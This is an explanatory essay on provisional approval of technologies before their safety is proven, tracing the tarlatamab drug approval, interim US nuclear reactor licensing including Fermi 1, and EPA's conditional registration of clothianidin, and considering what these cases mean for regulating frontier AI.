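# Provisional approval of technologies before their safety is proven, and its use for frontier AI

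## What provisional approval is

Provisional approval is permission to use a technology before a regulator has all the evidence it normally requires. The permission carries conditions, and the main one is usually that someone supplies the missing evidence later. Governments have used such arrangements, under many names, for nuclear reactors, pesticides, medicines, emergency medical products and health software.

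Tarlatamab, a lung cancer drug, went from provisional to full approval in eighteen months. On 16 May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company Amgen sell it to adults whose small cell lung cancer had spread widely and had grown again after chemotherapy. The FDA based this decision on tumour shrinkage. *FDA grants accelerated approval to tarlatamab-dlle* (ESMO, 2024), the European Society for Medical Oncology's copy of the agency's announcement, reports that tumours shrank in 40% of 99 patients, for a median of 9.7 months. All 99 took tarlatamab, so the trial could not show whether they lived longer than they would have on chemotherapy. Amgen was already running a larger trial to find out, and the FDA warned that continued approval might depend on confirming a benefit. FDA (2025) reported that in a randomised trial of 509 patients, median survival was 13.6 months on tarlatamab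 and 8.3 months on chemotherapy. The agency gave the drug full approval on 19 November 2025.

### Approval, refusal and unregulated release

Under ordinary approval, a regulator makes a firm test its product before release, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow the release. This is how *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation. Rules that require testing but don't let the regulator block a release fall outside this definition. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers of certain AI models to report test results to the government, but did not make permission to release a model depend on those results.

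Under provisional approval, a regulator can still veto a product, but part of the testing takes place after the regulator's decision. Under full approval, the regulator has received and accepted the required tests. Refusal keeps the product off the market until that happens, although research on it can continue. Under unregulated release, no regulator has a veto, and the developer decides how much evidence is enough.

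Fully approved products can have unfinished studies too, so the line between provisional and full approval is less clear than it looks. When the FDA gave tarlatamab full approval, it reminded Amgen that some commitments from 2024 were still open (*Approval Package*, 2025). Carpenter and Ezell also list what drug regulators do after an ordinary approval: they inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, revise labels and order further trials. Any obligation to supply evidence, monitor or report after permission is a post-approval duty. An approval is provisional only if the permission depends on such a duty, because the regulator has not yet seen the evidence that would ordinarily justify putting the product on sale.

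### The six parts

Provisional regimes differ a great deal in their law and vocabulary, but six parts are enough to compare them.

1. An entry standard: the evidence a product needs before it gets even provisional permission. Accelerated approval, the FDA pathway that tarlatamab took, accepts a surrogate measure, which is a quick measurement (tumour shrinkage) in place of the outcome that matters (survival). It does not accept every such result. In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for another drug against the same cancer, ifinatamab deruxtecan. Fidler (2026), in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, reported that the FDA had indicated that the response rates in their mid-stage trial were not sufficient. The companies' statement, Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Biologics License Application for Certain Patients*, describes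 the pathway as one for serious conditions with an unmet medical need, so tarlatamab's success may itself have raised the bar for later arrivals.

2. A scope limit: a restriction on who may use the technology, where, or how much, while evidence is incomplete. Tarlatamab's approval covered only adults whose disease had progressed during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The full approval of 2025 kept that wording, which suggests that the limit marked out where Amgen had tested the drug and was never a special precaution for the provisional period. Some other regimes use scope more deliberately, to hold down the damage if the permission turns out to be a mistake.

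3. A named piece of missing evidence. The FDA's letter of May 2024 named two. One was a randomised trial to verify the benefit, which is a confirmatory study: a study that the regulator requires after approval to settle the question it left open. The other was an analysis of long-term data on known dangers of the drug. Naming the study matters because a firm can fail to deliver a trial, whereas it is hard to say when a firm has failed at a general duty to keep watching. Even a named study may answer a slightly different question, though. FDA's *Project Confirm* notes that companies often run confirmatory trials in patients at an earlier stage of treatment than those whom the provisional approval covers.

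4. A deadline. The company and the FDA agree, at the time of approval, on projected dates for finishing the trial and for submitting the final report, and the agency may insist that the trial is already under way. FDA's *Ongoing*, a public list of cancer approvals that still await confirmation, shows the completion date originally projected for each. A projected date does not end anything by itself. Lurbinectedin, an older drug for the same lung cancer, received accelerated approval in 2020 and still held it on that basis when FDA reviewers assessed tarlatamab in 2025.

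5. A party who must produce the evidence. In drug regulation this is the firm that sells the product. Carpenter and Ezell give two reasons why firms go along with a regulator's demands. The regulator's bar for release is higher than the firm's own, so firms test more than they otherwise would. And because the newest drugs earn the most, even a profitable firm wants to look reliable to the agency that will judge its next one. The force of the veto over the current product is weaker once that product is on sale, however, and a firm that expects bad news then has a reason to be slow.

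6. A way to end permission. A regulator can revoke it after a bad result, which usually means that the regulator has to act and the firm can resist. The alternative is expiry by default, a rule under which permission ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it. In both cases some time can pass between the evidence that an approval should end and the actual end of use. That interval is the withdrawal lag.

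Tarlatamab had all six, and the trial succeeded, so its case did not test the power to end permission. Other approvals still await trial results. In 2026, Bayer's drug sevabertinib, for a genetically defined lung cancer, gained an expanded provisional approval based on tumour response. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that its continued approval for first-line use may depend on a trial that is still running.

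### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a product that does harm or reject one that would have done good. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but gathering it takes time, and in the meantime the product is either on the market or off it.

The wait for tarlatamab would have been eighteen months. In the confirmatory trial, half the patients on chemotherapy had died by about 8.3 months. If the FDA had insisted on survival data, most people whose cancer came back in May 2024 would probably have died before they could buy the drug. The harm from keeping out a good product is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the particular patients it would have helped.

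In the same trial, 56% of the patients who took tarlatamab had cytokine release syndrome, an overreaction of the immune system that can kill, and in 17% it was serious. If the trial had shown no gain in survival, patients would have risked this for a year and a half without benefit, and some would have passed up a better treatment. In May 2024 the FDA did not know whether tarlatamab extended survival.

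A little arithmetic makes the trade explicit. Let *p* be the chance, on present evidence, that the product is good. Let *G* be the gain from each month of use if it is good, and *H* the harm from each month of use if it is bad. Let *W* be the number of months people would wait under refusal, and *X* the number of months a bad product would stay in use under provisional approval. Permission now is better than waiting when

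*p* × *G* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *H* × *X*

The left side is the loss from refusing permission, and the right side is the harm from granting it mistakenly. If *G* equals *H* and a bad product leaves the market as soon as the waiting period would have ended, permission makes sense when the product is more likely to be good than bad. If the study runs late and withdrawal is slow, so that a bad product stays on the market three times as long as the waiting period, the chance that the product is good has to be above three in four.

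Most of the six parts affect one of these quantities. The entry standard sets a minimum for *p*, while the deadline, the responsible party and the way to end permission all affect *X*. A scope limit that halves use equally across all groups halves both sides of the comparison, so the result stays the same. Limiting scope also limits the worst possible loss, which has some value to a cautious regulator. But it makes the comparison more favourable only if it directs the product towards people who stand to gain more or lose less, as a restriction to patients with few other options does.

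Provisional approval accepts a greater risk of admitting a harmful product in order to reduce the risk of keeping out a good one. This is worthwhile only while *X* stays short. A regime that grants early permission but cannot collect the evidence, or cannot act on it, has only lowered its standard for approval.

### Missing evidence of benefit and missing evidence of safety

The same calculation can apply to approvals that leave very different questions open. Accelerated drug approval mainly relaxes the requirement to prove benefit. Doctors who prescribed the cancer drug tarlatamab in 2024 had a prominent warning about its most serious known side effects, but no proof that shrinking tumours meant longer lives. Some safety questions remained too, since the FDA also demanded long-term safety data. Pesticide and reactor regulators have gone further and allowed products into use before questions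 about safety itself were settled.

It matters who carries the risk. A patient with a fatal cancer can weigh a drug's dangers against its possible benefits and refuse it. People who live near a reactor, or keep bees beside a treated field, carry a risk that someone else accepted for them, and they may get little of the benefit. The harm may also continue after approval ends, since withdrawing a licence does not clean up contaminated ground. The inequality above treats *H* as a steady monthly harm that stops when use stops, and that assumption fails for lasting harms.

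Safety is also harder to demonstrate than benefit. A trial can measure benefit by comparing two groups, but the harms in question are often too rare for any trial to detect. As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in *n* patients, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. So if 99 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate of that injury could still be about 3%. Ruling out a risk of one in a million by observation alone would take about three million patients.

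Drug regulators manage because they mostly know which harms to look for, as Carpenter and Ezell explain. Liver damage is a familiar danger with established measurements, and the common adverse events occur often enough for statistical analysis. A period without reported problems after approval is much weaker evidence of safety when nobody has a good list of what could go wrong.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

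Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One proposal, borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, is to judge whether these models are fit for release using a safety case written by the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out what one would contain, and assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. As an illustration, it treats a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. By the rule of thumb above, confirming through observation that a model stays below that figure would take about thirty million years of trouble-free operation, so the case has to rest mostly on argument. The simplest candidate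 is an inability argument, a safety case based on the claim that a model lacks the capability to cause a given serious harm. Developers can support it by testing for the dangerous capability and not finding it.

Inability arguments stop working when models become capable enough. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. The evidence gap is a period in which inability arguments no longer hold and no one has established any other safety case. A regulator who demands proof during such a period keeps every model of that kind off the market, possibly for years. Without any requirement, the decision is left to the developers, who released models with safety questions open in 2025 and 2026. Provisional approval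 is an obvious middle option, but the missing evidence would concern safety, which makes frontier AI more like reactors and pesticides than cancer drugs. Carpenter and Ezell add that it is hard to say exactly what the regulated product is, and that nobody can attach a probability to some of the possible harms. Drug regulators seldom face these two difficulties on this scale.

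## Nuclear reactors licensed on interim terms in the United States, 1954 to 1991

When private nuclear power began in the United States, companies were allowed to build reactors that nobody had yet shown to be safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to companies and made the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both licensing them and promoting the industry. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes the agency as promoter, subsidiser, inspector and enforcer all at once.

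### Construction before the safety finding

Under the Act, a company first obtained a construction permit and built its plant, then applied for a licence to operate it. Before granting that licence, the AEC had to find that the plant would operate with adequate protection for public health and safety. The Act did not specify what the AEC had to find before issuing a construction permit.

An Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulation let companies start building a reactor before they could supply all the technical information, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) explains. A company had to state what was missing, why, and roughly when it would arrive. The AEC could then grant a provisional construction permit if it had enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at the site without undue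 risk. It made the definitive finding later, on the finished design. The permit lapsed if the company missed the completion date, unless the AEC extended that date for good cause.

Building a reactor exposes nobody to radiation, so in principle the only risk of a construction permit was to the company, which might build a plant it could never run. Industry witnesses complained about this to Congress in 1954, but Congress left the bill as it was. Senator Hubert Humphrey had the opposite worry, that the AEC would feel obliged to license a reactor once a company had spent a large sum on it.

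### The permit for Fermi 1

The first contested case concerned a reactor later named Fermi 1. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities and equipment manufacturers, applied to build it at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that uses fast neutrons and produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Engineers had little experience with the type, and a small experimental breeder, EBR-I, had partly melted in November 1955. Its chain reaction had sped up as the fuel got hotter, and nobody knew exactly why.

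The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported by letter on 6 June 1956. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, reproduces much of the letter. The committee knew of no facts showing that the reactor was unsafe for the site, but it had too little information to give assurance that it was safe. It wanted proof that the EBR-I instability could not recur, and evidence that the containment building would survive a melted core. It also doubted that enough experiments could be finished before PRDC's planned start-up.

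The members agreed on the letter but differed on how likely the experiments were to settle matters. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95% and reported that some colleagues were as low as 50%. He also wrote that new technologies produce surprises, many of them matters of "apparently trivial detail" that turn out to affect safety. No list of experiments could address that concern, so he argued for a prototype. British regulators would later try to settle more design questions before construction, but in 1956 there was no finished design.

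PRDC responded by promising much of the experimental work the committee wanted. The AEC's staff then recommended a permit, arguing that the problems could be solved in time. On 1 August three commissioners voted in favour and one, Thomas Murray, voted against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. He supported this one because waiting might delay an important programme and he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. The permit, dated 4 August, barred PRDC from operating the reactor until a final report gave reasonable assurance of safety.

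Three labour unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. Their motives were political as well as safety-related, since organised labour favoured publicly owned power. The challenge forced the first public hearing on the safety of a nuclear plant, which ran from January to August 1957. Four members of the advisory committee testified that they stood by their 1956 letter despite the information that had arrived since. The AEC had told its employees not to appear voluntarily for any other party and had warned its consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest law. It later narrowed the warning, but too late to help the unions. According to Mazuzan and Walker, no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions.

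### The judgment of 1961

The AEC kept the permit in force. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in June 1960 by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court a year later.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the AEC could put off its definitive safety finding until PRDC applied to operate. The regulation worded the first finding more tentatively than the second, and he thought there was good reason for this because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC had known of the practice for years without objecting, and the AEC had issued nine such permits for developmental power reactors.

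The unions had argued that the AEC would later be unable to ignore the money PRDC had spent. Brennan replied that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment and that PRDC was building at its own risk. PRDC still needed a full hazards report, a public report by the advisory committee, and a safety finding that the unions could contest at a hearing and then in court. It could then raise the reactor to full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each. The Court would not assume that these safeguards would fail.

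Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He argued partly from the text of the Act, which treated a construction permit as a licence, so in his view the AEC had to make its safety finding before construction or not at all. He also pointed out that the AEC had conceded that no one had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

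The rest of his argument was about how the AEC would behave once millions had gone into a plant. By then, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". This momentum came partly from the wish to rescue the investment. It also came from the agency's reluctance to be responsible for a white elephant, since the AEC had approved the plant's construction. Brennan's answer addressed what the AEC was allowed to consider, but not what would actually influence it.

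### The partial melt of 1966

Fermi 1 sustained its first chain reaction in August 1963 and ran at low power for about two years. It received its high-power licence in December 1965, according to *Fermi*, a short plant history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over regulation from the AEC in 1975.

In June and August 1966, workers noticed that the liquid sodium used to cool the reactor was far too hot when it came out of some fuel assemblies. *Meltdown Proof*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, puts the worst readings at nearly 50% above average. To investigate, the operators moved some assemblies and restarted the reactor. On 5 October, at about 30% of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Two assemblies had partly melted. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, notes that something had blocked 97% of the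 coolant flow to them.

Finding the cause took most of a year. In August 1967, according to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*, workers lowered a periscope into the bottom of the vessel and saw a loose piece of zirconium. The vessel contained conical guides, a safety feature that would spread out molten fuel if the core melted, so that the fuel could not collect and restart a chain reaction. Thin zirconium liners protected the guides from the heat. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that two of the six liners broke free and that the flowing sodium carried them up against the core. The owners never replaced the liners because, according to later analysis, the accident they were meant for could not happen.

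The accident caused no abnormal release of radioactivity. The reactor was out of service for three years and nine months and closed for good in 1972. The Los Angeles Times article *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016) faults the staff for dismissing odd readings as anomalies and for failing to learn from a similar melt at a test reactor in California in 1959.

Brooks had been right about trivial details. The committee's named questions concerned instability, melting and containment, and even complete answers would not have revealed a loose liner. The committee had asked for design work to stop falling fuel from forming a critical mass, the danger the guides addressed. A prototype would have helped only if it had the same liners and ran long enough for one to come off. Raising power gradually was probably more useful, because the reactor was still at less than a third of full output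 when the blockage did its damage.

### Whether money bent the decision

Fermi 1 is weaker evidence for Douglas's view than it first appears. The AEC licensed the plant, which partly melted within a year, but it would also have licensed the plant if it had honestly weighed nine more years of research and found them convincing. Nor had the AEC knowingly accepted the fault that caused the melt.

The early history is better evidence for him. On 28 June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional subcommittee that PRDC had already spent $8 million, that it would break ground on 8 August, and that he meant to attend. The commissioners had not yet voted on the permit, which the AEC issued four days before the ceremony. The unions asked the AEC to suspend the permit during the hearing, but it refused, and PRDC kept building. A company witness in 1957 put the total cost at about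 $43 million. By 1960 Time was calling it an $83 million plant, though the two figures may not count the same things. PRDC filled the main cooling system with sodium in December 1960. The Supreme Court said six months later that the company was building at its own risk, but PRDC had already taken much of that risk by then.

The pressure to approve reactors therefore began before construction, and it came partly from the AEC's own wish to see private reactors succeed. Making the safety finding sooner, as Douglas wanted, would have removed the pressure created by a finished plant but not this earlier pressure.

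### Emergency cooling and the interim criteria of 1971

The next dispute involved plants already running. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering large reactors cooled by ordinary water. The fuel in these reactors keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it could melt if a main pipe broke and the water escaped. In 1966 the AEC recognised that the containment structure might not keep in the radioactivity from such a melt. From then on, safety in the worst case depended on emergency core cooling systems, which pump water back into the reactor.

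No one had tested such a system in a working reactor. The AEC planned to do so in the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a reactor in Idaho designed so that operators could cause the accident deliberately. But in 1967 the agency refocused LOFT on emergency cooling, which forced a redesign. The contractor managed the work badly, and strict new quality standards slowed it further. By early 1970 officials expected the main experiments no sooner than late 1974.

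Safety research was also short of money, partly because of the licences themselves. The federal budget office asked why spending on it should grow when the AEC was already licensing substantial numbers of reactors as safe. The AEC correctly answered that most of these licences were only construction permits and that many questions remained open, but it did not get the increases it wanted. Annual spending on water-reactor safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly because the AEC gave priority to breeder reactors. Manufacturers declined to make up the difference, arguing that the AEC had raised the questions and should pay for the answers. Licence holders did not have to produce this evidence, unlike drug companies that are required to run a confirmatory trial.

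In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the emergency coolant back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model had one coolant loop, while real plants have two to four, so water in a real plant would have had other routes to the core. But the computer methods used to predict that emergency cooling would work in real plants had not predicted this failure. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal cladding around the fuel could swell more, and turn brittle at lower temperatures, than manufacturers claimed.

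The AEC asked Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer on its staff, to lead a review. He learned that the test model had already been dismantled and that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, but the *Washington Post* reported them on 26 May 1971. Within a month, before Hanauer's group had finished, the commissioners issued interim acceptance criteria that took effect immediately.

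The criteria required a plant's owner to show by calculation that after a pipe break the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, that water would cool it before it turned brittle, and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. The calculation had to assume, in line with the Idaho tests, that emergency coolant would not reach the core while the reactor was losing pressure. Owners of newer plants had three months to submit their analyses. Owners of plants licensed before 1968, which had rudimentary emergency systems, had until July 1974 to improve them. Some plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 7 or 8% at two Florida reactors and 2% at two others.

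These were real restrictions, and the industry fought the power cuts. Walker, who had full access to the agency's records, concludes that the AEC acted so quickly "primarily for political reasons". More than fifty plant applications were waiting, several regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. This is close to what Douglas had described, but across a whole industry. The AEC tightened its rules, but chose limits that most plants could meet while they kept running.

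### The hearing, and the evidence that came after it

The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the criteria when it intervened in the case over the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, calling them vague and the computer codes inadequate. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) traces this challenge to the spring of 1971, when Dan Ford came across an official notice giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on the plant. Some government scientists privately had similar doubts. William Cottrell's staff at Oak Ridge worried that cladding could turn brittle even below 2,300 degrees. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant in New York said it did not have enough information to grant one.

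Interim criteria also changed where opponents could make their case. In one case reproduced on Justia, opponents raised thirty-one safety objections to a plant. The licensing board treated about ten of these as challenges to AEC regulations or the cooling criteria and set them aside for possible referral to the commissioners. A general rule made on incomplete evidence could therefore keep a licensing board from considering evidence against a particular plant.

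In November 1971, the AEC announced a national hearing on the criteria, to begin the following January. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was already reviewing amendments by then, according to its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972). Researchers from the Idaho tests travelled to Washington for the hearing, and the AEC's staff did not file its closing position until April 1973. The permanent rule that followed lowered the maximum cladding temperature, which suggests that the critics had a point. LOFT's completion date slipped to 1971, 1972, 1973 "and beyond", according to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, and its nuclear experiments began too late to inform the permanent rule, which was already in force.

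In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth sued over twenty plants that the AEC had licensed on the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). They argued that meeting the criteria did not amount to the "definitive finding of safety" that the Supreme Court had said must come before operation. The AEC refused a request to close the plants or cut their power. It replied that none of the experts whom the critics cited supported such a step, and that compliance with the criteria gave reasonable assurance of safety (quoted in D.C. Circuit, 1975). The court upheld the refusal (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975). The AEC had not yet finished the permanent rule when it replied, so its assurance rested on provisional criteria.

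### The case for learning by operating

The regulators had a stronger case than their handling of the publicity suggested. Clifford Beck, an AEC official, observed that the agency had never been able to answer every safety question before licensing a plant. It relied instead on pessimistic assumptions, such as that the largest pipe would break completely and that every fuel rod would be equally hot. If new evidence was bad, the AEC could lower a plant's permitted power or order new equipment, and in 1971 it did both. Walker adds that the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved resolvable.

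Supporters also argued that operating a reactor provides evidence about its safety. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to PRDC, testified in 1957 that experiments at low power would give warning of instabilities long before they became dangerous. This is a good argument when faults show up in ordinary operation. The high sodium temperatures of 1966 were such a warning, but the staff did not understand it.

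Operating experience provides little evidence about rare accidents. Eleven nuclear plants were operating in the United States in the spring of 1971. A year without a major pipe break at any of them would have ruled out only rates above about one break per plant every four years, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. Operation could test emergency cooling only if such a break occurred. The evidence therefore had to come from deliberate experiments, which the AEC had allowed to fall behind.

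### Provisional and temporary operating licences

Some plants also held what were called provisional operating licences. The AEC meant these to cover a short first period, after which it would review the plant's performance and grant a full-term licence. Oyster Creek in New Jersey, Ginna in New York and San Onofre 1 in California all held theirs for many years. Once an owner had applied for the full-term licence, the provisional one stayed in force until the regulator decided, so the owner lost nothing if the decision was delayed.

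Oyster Creek's construction permit had already led to a dispute over how much evidence an applicant must supply. In December 1964 a licensing board found that the utility had not supplied enough data to show that the plant could run safely at its design power. The board granted the permit anyway, on condition that the utility supply the evidence within six months. The AEC's staff, the utility and the manufacturer, General Electric, protested that no applicant had ever needed to give so much detail at that stage. The commissioners sided with the board in May 1965. By then, partly because of this dispute, the staff had drafted thirty-three general design criteria so that applicants would know what to submit.

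Congress twice went further and authorised temporary operating licences, which let a finished plant start up before its licensing hearing was over. The unfinished step was mainly procedural, since the regulator's staff still had to review the plant's safety first. The purpose was to keep expensive finished plants from standing idle. Lawmakers could say so openly, while the AEC had to decide individual cases without considering the money involved.

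Meanwhile, the older plants no longer met all the rules for new ones. The NRC's Systematic Evaluation Program compared a group of early reactors, including Oyster Creek, Ginna and San Onofre 1, with current safety requirements one topic at a time. Where a plant fell short, the NRC could require changes or accept the difference if it judged the plant safe enough as a whole. The reactors generally kept running during the review. This spared their customers the cost of a shutdown, but it meant the NRC was judging plants that their owners had long since paid to build and whose electricity people already used.

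## Conditional pesticide registration and the clothianidin case, 1978 to 2026

Congress put provisional approval of pesticides in a statute, whereas reactor regulators in the 1950s had based theirs on a regulation they wrote themselves. Since 1978 the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) has let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) register a pesticide, meaning license it for sale, while some of the required studies are missing, but the maker must supply them later. The best-known case is clothianidin, an insecticide that EPA registered in 2003 on condition that its maker, Bayer, study its long-term effect on honeybee colonies.

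### Three routes to early registration

Under the ordinary standard in the U.S. Code, EPA registers a pesticide if it works as intended and its normal use will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". To decide whether effects are unreasonable, EPA has to weigh the pesticide's risks against the economic, social and environmental benefits of using it, according to *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A pesticide can therefore kill some bees and still meet the standard if it protects enough crops.

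The 1978 amendment began as a way to fix a problem with registering copies of existing pesticides, according to EPA's public guide *Conditional Pesticide Registration*. In 1972 Congress had told EPA to register a pesticide only if the agency had enough data to show that the product met the safety standard. Scientific requirements kept rising after that, so a firm that wanted to sell a copy of an old pesticide had to supply studies that the maker of the original had never done. If the firm lacked those studies, EPA had to refuse the copy, even though the original stayed on sale.

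Section 3(c)(7) of the Act solved this, and Congress used the occasion to go further. EPA can now grant a conditional registration for any of the following:

- a product identical or very similar to one already on the market, if approving it would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm;
- a new use of a registered pesticide, if the added risk is again not significant and the firm has supplied satisfactory data on the new use itself;
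- a pesticide whose active ingredient is in no registered product.

EPA can compare copies and new uses with what farmers already spray, but it has no such comparison for a new active ingredient, so the law adds further tests. EPA may register the ingredient with data missing only if the firm has not had a reasonable time to produce them since EPA first asked. EPA must also find that use in the meantime will cause no unreasonable adverse effect and is in the public interest. The registration lasts for "a period reasonably sufficient" to produce the data. By the end of that period, EPA must have received the data, and they must not show risks above the limits in its regulations.

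It is odd that EPA has to make the finding about harm in the meantime without studies it considers necessary for judging harm. Doing so makes sense if the existing evidence is already strong, or if the missing studies concern effects that would take many years of use to appear, but less sense for a chemical that stays in the soil after use stops.

In practice, permission ends only if EPA acts, although the law also reads as if it ends when the period does. EPA officials told GAO that they usually allow one to four years for submitting the data, and that a firm can ask for an extension or a waiver of the requirement. If the firm never submits the data, EPA may cancel the registration.

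### A study in place of a warning

Clothianidin is a neonicotinoid, a type of insecticide that attacks the nervous system of insects. Farmers mostly buy it as a seed coating. The growing plant absorbs it into its tissues, including its pollen and nectar. EPA saw it as an alternative to older, more toxic insecticides.

In February 2003 EPA's ecologists assessed clothianidin for use on maize and canola seed. They noted that it was toxic to honeybees and slow to disappear, with a field half-life of 277 to 1,386 days. They wanted a label warning that residues in pollen and nectar might harm bee larvae and eventually the hive.

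The ecologists then changed their advice in an addendum, which the campaigning groups Beyond Pesticides and Pesticide Action Network North America reproduced in their *Chronology of a core required study for clothianidin 2003-2010*. They suggested a conditional registration that would depend on a study of effects on the hive over time. The study had to follow the complete life cycle of worker bees and assess the queen's exposure. The ecologists put off the label warning until they had reviewed the results.

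Delaying the warning is hard to defend, because a sentence on a label costs little and is most useful to farmers and neighbouring beekeepers while the danger is uncertain.

The half-lives also affected how long any mistake would last. Suppose residues decay at a constant rate and a farmer sows treated seed in the same field every year. The residue just after sowing levels off at about 1.7 times one year's dose with the shorter half-life and six times with the longer one. If the farmer then stopped, the soil would take between two and a half and thirteen years to lose nine-tenths of the residue, so exposure would have continued even if the registration had been withdrawn after three years.

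EPA conditionally registered clothianidin on 30 May 2003. The agency's public table, *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2022* (2022), lists seven requirements for clothianidin, all due by 30 May 2006. EPA at first wanted the bee study sooner, then gave Bayer more time. The study arrived on 9 August 2006, ten weeks after the date in the table.

### The canola experiment

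Bayer's study took place in Canada, whose pesticide regulator had also asked for it. Researchers put hives in small fields of flowering canola, some grown from treated seed and some from untreated. After the bloom they moved the hives away and monitored them into the next spring. They found no difference between the two groups in bee deaths, the development of young bees or honey production.

Canola was a reasonable choice of crop, since bees like it and it offers them both nectar and pollen, but the small size of the fields was a serious weakness. Honeybees can forage several kilometres from the hive. A colony that forages within two kilometres of its hive covers about 1,250 hectares, and a one-hectare field is less than a tenth of 1% of that. The field's share of the bees' diet would be much larger than its share of the land, because bees will work a rich field next to the hive. The researchers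 found residues in the treated hives, but those colonies could also feed on untreated flowers, and bees from the untreated fields could visit treated ones within flying distance. Both effects make the two groups more alike, so the experiment could have missed a real harm.

EPA accepted the study in November 2007, fifteen months after receiving it. It reviewed the study again because Bayer also wanted to sell clothianidin for use on cotton and mustard seed. An internal memo of 2 November 2010, *Clothianidin Registration of Prosper T400 Seed Treatment on Mustard Seed* (DeCant and Barrett, 2010), reported that this second review had found deficiencies in the canola study. EPA's scientists had downgraded it from "acceptable" to "supplemental", so it no longer satisfied the requirement. DeCant and Barrett, an ecologist and a chemist, asked for another field study and wanted to see its design before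 the work began, a rule that would also have been sensible in 2003. They also recommended a label warning about bee larvae and the hive, similar to one their colleagues had put off seven years earlier.

### The dispute over the memo

The memo became public within weeks. Beyond Pesticides and Pesticide Action Network North America argued that EPA had no legal authority to allow a pesticide on the market without a study it had required. They said that without the study EPA could not determine whether clothianidin caused colony collapse disorder, the unexplained loss of whole colonies that was worrying beekeepers at the time, but they did not claim that it did. In 2010 and 2012 groups petitioned the agency to stop the use of clothianidin, and EPA refused a request to suspend it.

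According to GAO, EPA held that the study had some deficiencies but that the registered uses still met the legal standard. EPA later added that the dispute was about science and had nothing to do with the registration being conditional. This defense has some merit, because EPA has to judge all the evidence, including the benefits to farmers, and a weak study does not prove harm. But EPA's own scientists had asked for the study in 2003 because they could not otherwise settle the risk from pollen and nectar, and in 2010 DeCant and Barrett wrote that this risk remained uncertain. EPA was therefore maintaining that the uses met the legal standard without an answer to a question it had given Bayer three years to resolve.

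Bayer told the auditors that farmers needed clothianidin against pests that had become resistant to other products. It attributed honeybee deaths in 2008 to several causes, including incorrect application. DeCant and Barrett mention an incident in Germany in which clothianidin drifted off treated seed during planting and harmed bees. Careless planting may well explain such incidents, but EPA's legal standard covers pesticides as people commonly use them, so the risk includes mistakes they are likely to make.

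Drift during planting is also a different danger from residues in nectar. A perfect canola study would not have detected it.

Critics also complained about access to the evidence. In 2008 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA for its records on clothianidin. EPA denies that it was refusing to disclose them. It says it produced thousands of pages without a court order, and the parties agreed to end the case in October 2009.

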